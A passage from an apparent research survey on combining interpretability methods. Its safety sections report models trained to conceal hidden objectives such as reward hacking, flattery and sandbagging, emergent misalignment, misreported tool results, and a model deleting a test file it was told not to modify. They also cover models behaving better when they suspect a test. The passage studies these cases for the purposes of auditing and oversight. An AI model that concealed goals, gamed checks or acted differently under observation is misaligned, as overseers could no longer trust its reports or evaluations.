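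The second method, CircuitLens, traces a feature's activation back through the attention heads to the earlier tokens that contributed to it, and forward to the words it helped to produce. A language model then writes a description from those tokens alone. One feature in layer 12 was active on words with no obvious connection, but the traced tokens showed that each word referred to something already mentioned or followed a word like "the" or "this". CircuitLens also groups a feature's activating texts by the components that contributed to the activation. In layer 7, features had 4.5 groups on average, so a single short label may often cover several mechanisms.

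Both methods generally made it clearer what activates a feature, but they didn't solve the problem of predicting its effect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also scored whether changing a feature moves the output in the direction its description implies. Scores were low for every method, including the standard ones, with some improvement in later layers. They suspect that other features often do the same job, so changing one has little effect, and they suggest testing groups of features or whole circuits.

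Labels should work best for features that respond to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted such features in several models and measured the change in the logit of the matching word. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE, deleting these features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting random features of similar strength. The label therefore usually predicts the direction of the effect.

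The effects were often small, however. For content nouns, which made up about half of the features, the logit fell by 0.063 on average. If the other logits stay the same, that lowers the word's odds by about 6 per cent. For numbers and digits, the average fall was 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, deletions in the last quarter of the layers reduced the logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter, but early deletions disrupted the following layers more. The test is also narrow, because it measures only the probability that the word comes next. A feature that recognises "cat" as the model reads it may matter more for what the model later writes about the cat.

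The choice of SAE also affected the results. In Gemma-3-1B, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers with one family of SAEs and in 9 of 26 with another. Llama Scope showed the largest contrast, and its features seemed highly redundant. After a deletion, the matching word kept roughly its old rank for 96 to 98 per cent of Llama Scope features, compared with 62 to 71 per cent for Gemma Scope in the Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues' abstract presents this as a comparison on the same base model. But their experiments use Llama Scope only with Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, so differences between the models could explain the contrast.

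Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether a feature has the same effect in every context. They deleted one feature at a time from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded the change in all the logits, $\Delta_c$, for each context $c$. Their first measure of consistency is the average cosine similarity between the changes in different contexts:

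$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'} \cos(\Delta_c, \Delta_{c'})$$

A feature that always pushed the output in the same direction would score 1. Features for facts, such as the country a city is in, were compared with features for operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt.

The operation features clearly mattered. In one task, the model had to give the label that the prompt had assigned to a set of random words. Deleting nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while deleting nine similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent. Yet only 3 of the 239 operation features, and 25 of the 10,632 fact features with enough data, had effects in one consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 per cent of the fact features, depending on the type of SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

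These numbers probably understate how consistent fact features are. For one type of SAE, the selection method picked 12,900 features for "country", about a fifth of the dictionary, and many of those may have little to do with countries. The measure also covers the whole vocabulary, so a feature could reliably lower the logit of "France" and still score badly because of scattered changes to other words. The result therefore doesn't conflict with that of Cho and colleagues, who looked only at the word the label named.

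When a label correctly describes a feature as performing an operation, the feature's effects should differ between prompts. A feature that helps to copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and these changes point in different directions. A fairer test of the label "copies an earlier word" would be to identify the word the model should copy in each prompt, then check whether deleting the feature lowers that word's logit.

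## Have combined methods found things in trained models that simpler methods missed?

Removing gender from a classifier addressed a problem that was already known. Combining methods is more valuable if it reveals something that developers don't know and can't learn more easily by prompting the model, reading its outputs or training an ordinary probe.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran a blind test of this kind. They trained a language model to pursue and conceal an objective involving reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

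This shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide, but it doesn't show that they need access to the model's activations to do so. One technique from the audit works without that access. It makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, which may reveal information the model has learned to leave out of the assistant's messages. Four teams are also too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the hidden objective.

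Sheshadri and colleagues built a repeatable version. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught half the models their behaviour through example conversations and half through documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

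The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It had another model write many different openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Similar tools for writing user messages and for forcing the first words of an answer reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. None of these three tools reads activations. SAE features provided little benefit overall, and steering the model towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

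Tools that use activations helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, five such tools averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools did almost 4 points worse than chat.

In one case, SAE features clearly helped. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws, and chat alone revealed this in 1 run out of 16. Features related to regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. But two of the tools that only vary the prompts succeeded in 15 runs each. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and none of the tools that use activations helped expose this behaviour. Sampling user messages worked in 14 or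 15 runs out of 16, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour, because this produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

*AuditBench* doesn't directly test combined methods, since the agent got only one extra tool at a time and none of the tools traced circuits. The SAE tool listed features active on 50 general prompts but didn't compare them with the original Llama's. The agent also failed to use some good evidence. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have done better.

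Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game, run by Taylor and colleagues, in which teams that could only prompt the models failed to identify which ones were deliberately underperforming.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers discovered this by reading outputs. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tried to find out why it happens. They used dictionary features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning:

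1. Train an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of the model, using ordinary pre-training text.
2. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit bad behaviour, and compute how much each feature's average activation has changed.
3. Take the 1,000 features with the largest increases and steer the original model with each of them.
4. Keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of the answers coherent.
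5. Subtract each of these from the misaligned models, and read the texts that activate it most.

The feature with the strongest effect was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is evidence that it plays a causal role. Steering with the toxic persona increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the team chose the ten features out of 1,000 for their steering effects, and didn't trace how fine-tuning activates them or how they change the answers. Wang and colleagues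 suggest that this may require work on circuits.

Two later papers add stricter controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a second model, fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Comparing the two fine-tuned models rules out features that became more active only because the data was about, say, medicine. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona directions before training any misaligned model and compares them with matched random directions. This helps answer the objection that the persona is only a description of a model that is already misaligned.

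Simpler methods gave some of the same information. When OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, became misaligned through reinforcement learning, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Wang and colleagues say SAEs let them progress faster than simpler ways of finding directions, but this is their impression and they didn't measure it. Correcting the behaviour didn't require interpretability either. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent.

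The toxic persona feature was most useful as an early warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. With only 5 per cent bad data, the feature was already much more active, although the models still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 test prompts. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. But a mean-difference direction from the fully misaligned models might have given the same warning, and would have taken much less compute to make.

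It is harder to find a problem that nobody has described yet. Wang and colleagues partly tested this by ranking features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data alone, without the prompts that elicit misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so someone reading the list might have suspected a problem before seeing a malicious answer. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that a brief fine-tuning run with an obvious effect is easy to audit.

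### Why a model misreported a result

Some of the most detailed uses of combined methods are in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about tests of new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include tools from mechanistic interpretability.

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes a case in which researchers used both feature reading and circuit tracing. Automated tests had found that the model sometimes misreported tool results. In one example, a faulty tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was being deliberately deceptive.

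They then built an attribution graph, which showed two competing routes to the answer. One led from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other led from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool, through a feature for numbers ending in 91. The model's final answer followed the second route. Anthropic concluded that the model had relied on its earlier calculation and had not intended to deceive anyone.

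Here, circuit tracing corrected a hasty interpretation of features. But the graph shows only where the number 491 came from, not why the model said the tool had produced it. Features for deception were also active after the model wrote the number. When researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?", which suggests it recognised the report as false.

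A behavioural experiment could have tested the same explanation with problems too hard for the model to solve without the tool. If the model had relied on its earlier calculation, it should report the tool's result correctly on those problems. Anthropic doesn't describe such an experiment, or an intervention on either route in the graph.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Its outputs can reveal that it suspects a test, if it says so, but not how it would have behaved without that suspicion. Steering can provide some evidence of how it would have behaved.

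Anthropic compared SAE features from different stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training and found a large increase in features for recognising evaluations. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that subtracting an evaluation-awareness vector from the model's activations raised its misalignment score from 0 per cent in the ordinary test to 8 per cent.

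For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made four such vectors from pairs of prompts, such as one describing the assistant as being tested and one describing it as having a conversation. The researchers subtracted each vector, scaled to a tenth of the typical size of an activation. As controls, they used vectors from pairs with no relevant meaning, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

The vector for testing versus conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions from operators. The controls and the other three vectors had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever vector the researchers subtracted. Steering did not change scores on two biology tasks, so it provided no evidence that the model was hiding its abilities.

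These results may underestimate the effect of recognising a test, because steering didn't fully remove that recognition. In the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated explicit mentions of being tested, but an activation oracle still often found signs that the model was aware of the test. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words, so its descriptions can be wrong.

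In April 2026, Anthropic used a similar tool, called an activation verbalizer, on Claude Mythos Preview. After excluding test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring, Anthropic found that 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In internal use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, the rate was about 0.3 per cent (7 of roughly 2,700 turns), and the model never mentioned being tested.

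Someone reading only the outputs would have missed most of these cases. A mean-difference probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, though this doesn't show which of the two was wrong. Steering an early version of the model against three related vectors again moderately increased misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, but the rate stayed below those of unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

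The tools also gave different results for an episode in training, when Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. On about 10 per cent of the tokens, the verbalizer described concerns about grading, although the model never wrote about grading. SAE features indicated that the model knew it was breaking a rule but showed no awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects its SAE lacked the right feature. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about grading influenced the deletion. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again found that awareness of grading was significant and not always explicit.

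By November 2026, the reported rates were much higher. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema quotes rates of 43 per cent of test conversations for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, because they count whole conversations instead of single turns and use a different scoring method. A conversation counts if a judge model decides that awareness of a test shaped one of the tested model's choices. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

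In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a simple prompt to test Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced alongside Mythos 5.2. On a task designed to tempt it to cheat, the model took a shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of attempts without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It took far less work than looking inside the model, but it didn't measure the effect of removing a model's existing suspicion that it is being tested. A prompt might not remove that suspicion, because telling the model that a situation is real might only make it more suspicious.

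### Steering and detection against simple baselines

Investigations like these don't systematically compare their methods with simpler ones. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) provides a systematic comparison for detecting known concepts and steering towards them. It uses 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with the concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features.

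A language model judged each steered answer on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Each score ran from 0 to 2, and the overall score was their harmonic mean. An answer that scored 2, 2 and 0 therefore got 0 overall. These are averages over the models and layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
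| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

SAE features did worse than a mean difference at both detection and steering, and prompting steered far better than either. Using labelled examples to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but not steering. The high score for word counts suggests that the detection task was fairly easy, perhaps because a language model had written the examples and made the concepts obvious. Detection scores above 0.9 are therefore weak evidence that these methods would detect a subtle concept such as deception.

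Poor labels may also have limited the performance of SAE features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each tag with features that were active on many words in posts with that tag, removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features came close to the LoRA score in *AxBench* but remained below prompting.

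The comparison favours the SAE features, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the concepts that the features matched best. They also took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher with the simpler Stack Exchange tags, and LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that choosing a steering strength for each feature also helped. Wu and colleagues did the same for each concept in *AxBench*, although Jørgensen and Hansen say that *AxBench* used one strength for all.

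Still, the rerun shows that *AxBench* underestimated what well-chosen features can do. Features selected only for what they detect worked nearly as well as features also checked for their likely effect on the output, so a good label did help predict what a feature does. But Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model, and consider it more useful for research than for products.

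As with SAE probes, poor results on known concepts don't rule out using features to discover unexpected ones, as Wang and colleagues did with the toxic persona.

### Usefulness or understanding

Nanda and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team have argued for a pragmatic approach: judging interpretability tools by how well they do on measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal, instead of aiming to reverse-engineer whole models. The Sonnet 4.5 steering result supports this view, since a simple vector changed the result of a safety test without anyone tracing a circuit. *AuditBench* also supports it, since tools with access to activations often did worse than varied prompts.

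*Balancing rigor and utility* broadly agrees but objects that the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice if success on a substitute task stopped reflecting progress toward the real goal. For example, a tool might become very good at finding behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into models but still miss ones that arise in ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues give reasons for continuing to work on methods that learn features without labels. They hope such methods can warn of misbehaviour nobody has thought to test for, and they think circuit analysis may be needed to explain how the features produce behaviour. Their position largely fits with the pragmatic view, because they too judged SAEs by their usefulness in a particular investigation.

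Understanding the mechanism matters most when a result has two plausible explanations. Steering against test awareness made Opus 4.6 cooperate more with misuse, which may be how the model behaves outside tests. But Anthropic points out that suspecting a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, even in real conversations. Steering would then have weakened a safeguard that works in ordinary use, and the model would look more dangerous in the steered test than it is. Tracing how the awareness features affect refusals, in both tests and realistic requests, could help distinguish between these explanations.

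## When one method checks another, do their errors cancel or add up?

A second method strengthens the evidence only if it could have shown that the first was wrong. Tracing features back from a toxicity probe combines two methods, but the tracing doesn't check the probe. If the probe detects rude words instead of an intent to harm, even a flawless trace will lead to features for rude words.

### Chains and cross-checks

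In a chain of methods, each step starts from the result of the previous one. For example, a researcher labels texts, finds a direction that separates them, attributes the score along that direction to features, and names the resulting circuit. Suppose each step has a 90 per cent chance of being right if the earlier steps were right. The final claim then has about a 66 per cent chance of being right ($0.9^4 \approx 0.66$), and extra care in the last step can't make up for bad labels in the first.

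In a cross-check, two methods test the same claim by different routes. Take the claim that a certain direction carries the truth value of a statement. A probe can test whether the direction separates true from false statements on a new topic, and patching can test whether changing the activation along it changes the model's verdict. Suppose the claim starts at even odds, and each check passes with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Two independent passes give odds of

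$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.9}{0.3}\times\frac{0.9}{0.3} = 9$$

or 90 per cent. The calculation changes if the checks share a weakness, for instance because both use the same contrast prompts and the true statements in them are also the more familiar ones.

| Result | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
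| Two passes, independent checks | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Two passes, partly shared errors | 0.81 | 0.18 | 82% |
| Two passes, second check repeats the first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
| One pass and one failure, independent checks | 0.09 | 0.21 | 30% |

The third row assumes that a false claim that has passed the first check has a 60 per cent chance of passing the second. In the fourth row, the second check always agrees with the first, so it adds nothing. Some published tests come close to this. For example, Palit and colleagues selected features because they raised the probe score, so the score was very likely to fall when they removed those features.

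Philosophers of science use the term "robustness" for agreement between varied lines of evidence. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a study of an astronomical image, explains that such agreement protects an inference from faulty assumptions. The classic example is Jean Perrin's argument that atoms exist. Several very different measurements of Avogadro's number agreed, and no single mistake was likely to have affected them all. For interpretability, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* recommends a similar framework by Vilas and colleagues, based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation becomes more trustworthy by passing many kinds of test.

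### Errors that two methods can share

The most obvious shared source of error is the dataset. A part-of-speech probe might score well by memorising that "walk" is usually a verb. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, the experimenter gives each word a random label and uses it throughout the dataset, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If it scores 95 per cent on the real task and 80 per cent on the control, its selectivity is only 15 points, and much of its success could come from memorising words.

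A control has to test for the shortcut a probe might use. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes on hidden states from chains of reasoning. These probes could do well just by recognising a state's position, because states early in the chain led to the right answer more often. In one control, they shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at their main layers beat this control, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 in Llama and 0.263 in Qwen, so the probes were using more than position.

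Low selectivity isn't always due to the probe, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, although other tests suggested that it was highly selective. Activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random label in the control task. This violates the assumption behind control tasks that activations contain no information about the labels.

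Random labels also can't reveal a cue that accompanies the concept in the dataset, such as the question marks in Smith and colleagues' harmless prompts. Finding such a cue requires new prompts that contain the cue or the concept but not both, preferably in a different format. If the second method in a cross-check uses those prompts, it no longer relies on the first method's dataset.

Another useful control is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places where brain activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of places tested.

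The paper reports a similar problem with probes. A sentiment probe did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but it did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Part-of-speech probes beat those on the random copies only at the middle layers. A random network still passes on information about which words are in its input, and a sentiment probe may be able to rely on a word like "awful" alone.

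In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Random layers after the embeddings lowered this to 38 per cent, while the trained layers did somewhat better. To claim that the layers compute a concept, a researcher should therefore report how far the trained model exceeds the random one, instead of how far it exceeds guessing. With $B$ random copies, the significance of the result is

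$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

A dictionary can also be a shared source of error. If an SAE has no feature for a concept, a probe on its features and a circuit built from them will both miss that concept. Automatically generated labels may not reveal the problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs trained on random transformers often scored about as well for interpretability as those trained on real ones. Tests with labelled data distinguish them better. In *SAEBench* (2025), SAEs from a trained model did clearly better than those from a random model at probing with a few features and at removing spurious correlations, though slightly worse on one other supervised test. A researcher can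 also repeat the analysis with a separately trained dictionary, or with a partly random one as Korznikov and colleagues did.

Probes, mean differences and distributed alignment search (DAS) all look for straight directions, so they may all give the same incomplete answer if a concept isn't linear. Comparing the chosen direction with random ones of the same length shows whether an effect is specific to it, but can't test whether the concept is linear, because the random directions are straight too. Comparing it with the whole activation is more informative. In GPT-2 small, for example, patching the sentiment direction flipped far fewer answers than patching the whole activation at the same places. The difference shows how much the direction could have missed, although the whole activation also carries information unrelated to sentiment.

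The last shared source of error is the researcher who labels the results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The network was small enough to list every possible circuit. Of these, 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer valid explanations, so the problem may be less extreme in models that learn many tasks.

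With so many acceptable readings, people can easily find the one they expected. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers go through several rounds of guessing and testing before settling on a description of a circuit, but rarely publish the failed rounds. If a wrong description passes a test 30 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of five wrong descriptions passes is $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83 per cent. One remedy is for someone who doesn't know the hypothesis to name the features, and for researchers to write down what each intervention should do before trying it.

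### How stable are circuits?

Before using a circuit to check a probe, it helps to know whether a slightly different analysis would have found the same circuit. Researchers usually measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 12 have an overlap of 12/28, or 0.43.

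*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the overlap of circuits that attribution patching found in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. It used three standard tasks, including subject-verb agreement. The last column gives the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

| What changed between analyses | Average overlap | Different answers |
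|---|---|---|
| Random resampling of the same examples | 0.561 | 44% |
| New examples of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Oddly, resampling the same examples changed the circuits more than using new examples did. The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the team didn't paraphrase the agreement task. The last column also suggests that many of these circuits were poor explanations, and poor explanations can differ in more ways.

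Changing the settings had a larger effect. On one task in Llama, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of inputs, so neither was preferable by this measure of accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

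Better estimates can remove some of the instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) refined integrated gradients by weighting each step's gradient by how much the activation changed during that step, instead of weighting all steps equally. Circuits from different samples then overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

But they also found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded versions of the same task. For subject-verb agreement, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. This makes new prompt formats harder to use as a control. If a circuit fails on a new format, the original result may have been an accident of the dataset, or the model may use another circuit for that format.

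Circuits with different connections can still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model copies a token from earlier in the prompt. Circuits found with rare tokens were larger than those found with common ones and contained different connections. But the connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared across most frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules using different components, and the tests distinguished the rules.

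*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from different reasonable analyses were almost uncorrelated in function. The circuits do contain information, since they were more stable than random ones of the same size (an instability of 0.27 against 0.42), but this result is less reassuring than that of Bayat Makou and colleagues. The two studies may disagree because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and varied the tokens, while *Explanation Multiplicity* varied choices such as the metric and the type of ablation. Researchers can't assume that two dissimilar circuits do the same thing without testing each on the other's inputs.

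Circuits can be highly stable, at least in image models. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits became more consistent as the number of images increased, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between runs with different random seeds. But a repeatable method can still be wrong, because it may pick up the same quirk of a dataset every time.

A later step in a chain of methods can give more stable results than an earlier one. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors by averaging the directions of the dictionary features in a circuit. Across resampled sets of examples, the circuits' connections overlapped by only 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. Averaging made the exact choice of connections matter less, so successful steering with such a vector is weak evidence for any particular connection in the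 circuit.

### Components that compensate for a missing one

Removing a component can also mislead, because later components may make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct contribution to it. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and someone who looked only at the ablation would underestimate the head's contribution to the ordinary run.

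Self-repair can be large. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more to compensate, and late MLPs that normally lowered the logit of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair after removing single heads on ordinary text, but its size varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the loss. They estimate very roughly that rescaling accounts for 30 per cent of this self-repair. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of everything else in the stream.

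"Repair" may be the wrong word for some of these cases. If MLP 9 in the earlier sentiment example subtracts 0.5 in response to head 7.3, removing the head also removes the subtraction, although no other component has taken over the head's function. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that such opposing effects are already present in the intact model. In the task with two names, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair to two heads that normally lower the right name's score. The paper also describes backup heads that compensate through a different mechanism.

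Real backups are a greater problem for ablation. If two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the network's output is "A or B", removing either neuron alone changes nothing, so ablating one at a time makes both look unimportant. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the known components first, then measuring how much the effect of removing each remaining component grows. In the example, B would become essential once A was removed.

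Direct attribution and ablation make a good cross-check because they tend to fail in different ways. Attribution isn't affected by self-repair but misses components that act through later ones. Ablation can detect those components but may underestimate any component with a backup. If the two methods disagree, there is reason to remove several components together rather than discard one of the results. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is usually too incomplete to hide the most important parts of a circuit, though it could affect borderline cases.

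Most of this evidence concerns the logits of output tokens. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether models also restore internal features after an ablation. If they do, deleting a concept's direction at one layer could leave performance unchanged even though the model normally uses that direction.

### Causal evidence for a badly chosen concept

Sharkey and colleagues argue that probes should only generate hypotheses, and that interventions and circuits supply the causal evidence probes lack. The work on adding months is a good example. Swapping identified a subspace, and switching off the few neurons that write into it badly damaged addition, when it could have left addition intact.

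Conversely, an intervention can make a badly chosen concept look well supported. It shows that a direction affects the model's behaviour, but not that the researcher has named the direction correctly. In LLaMA-2-13B, a direction for probable text made the model treat false statements as true almost as effectively as the direction for truth. Some searches can construct a parasite feature, which passes the swap test for a variable that the model doesn't use.

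Circuit analysis has this problem too, even though it works from the model's components. Sharkey and colleagues point out that people choose which task to find a circuit for, so the analysis still begins with a human concept. Averaging over a task's examples can also produce a circuit that approximates typical behaviour well but individual cases badly.

Both positions are right about different parts of a claim. A well-controlled intervention can support the causal claim that a direction changes the model's verdicts. The claim that the direction represents truth also requires ruling out rival concepts, using examples where each concept would lead to a different result. To distinguish truth from probability, the examples could be widely repeated false statements and true statements in unusual wording. A truth direction should separate them by whether they are true, and a probability direction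 by how likely the text is. Patching along each direction on the same statements would then show which one the model's verdicts follow when the two conflict.
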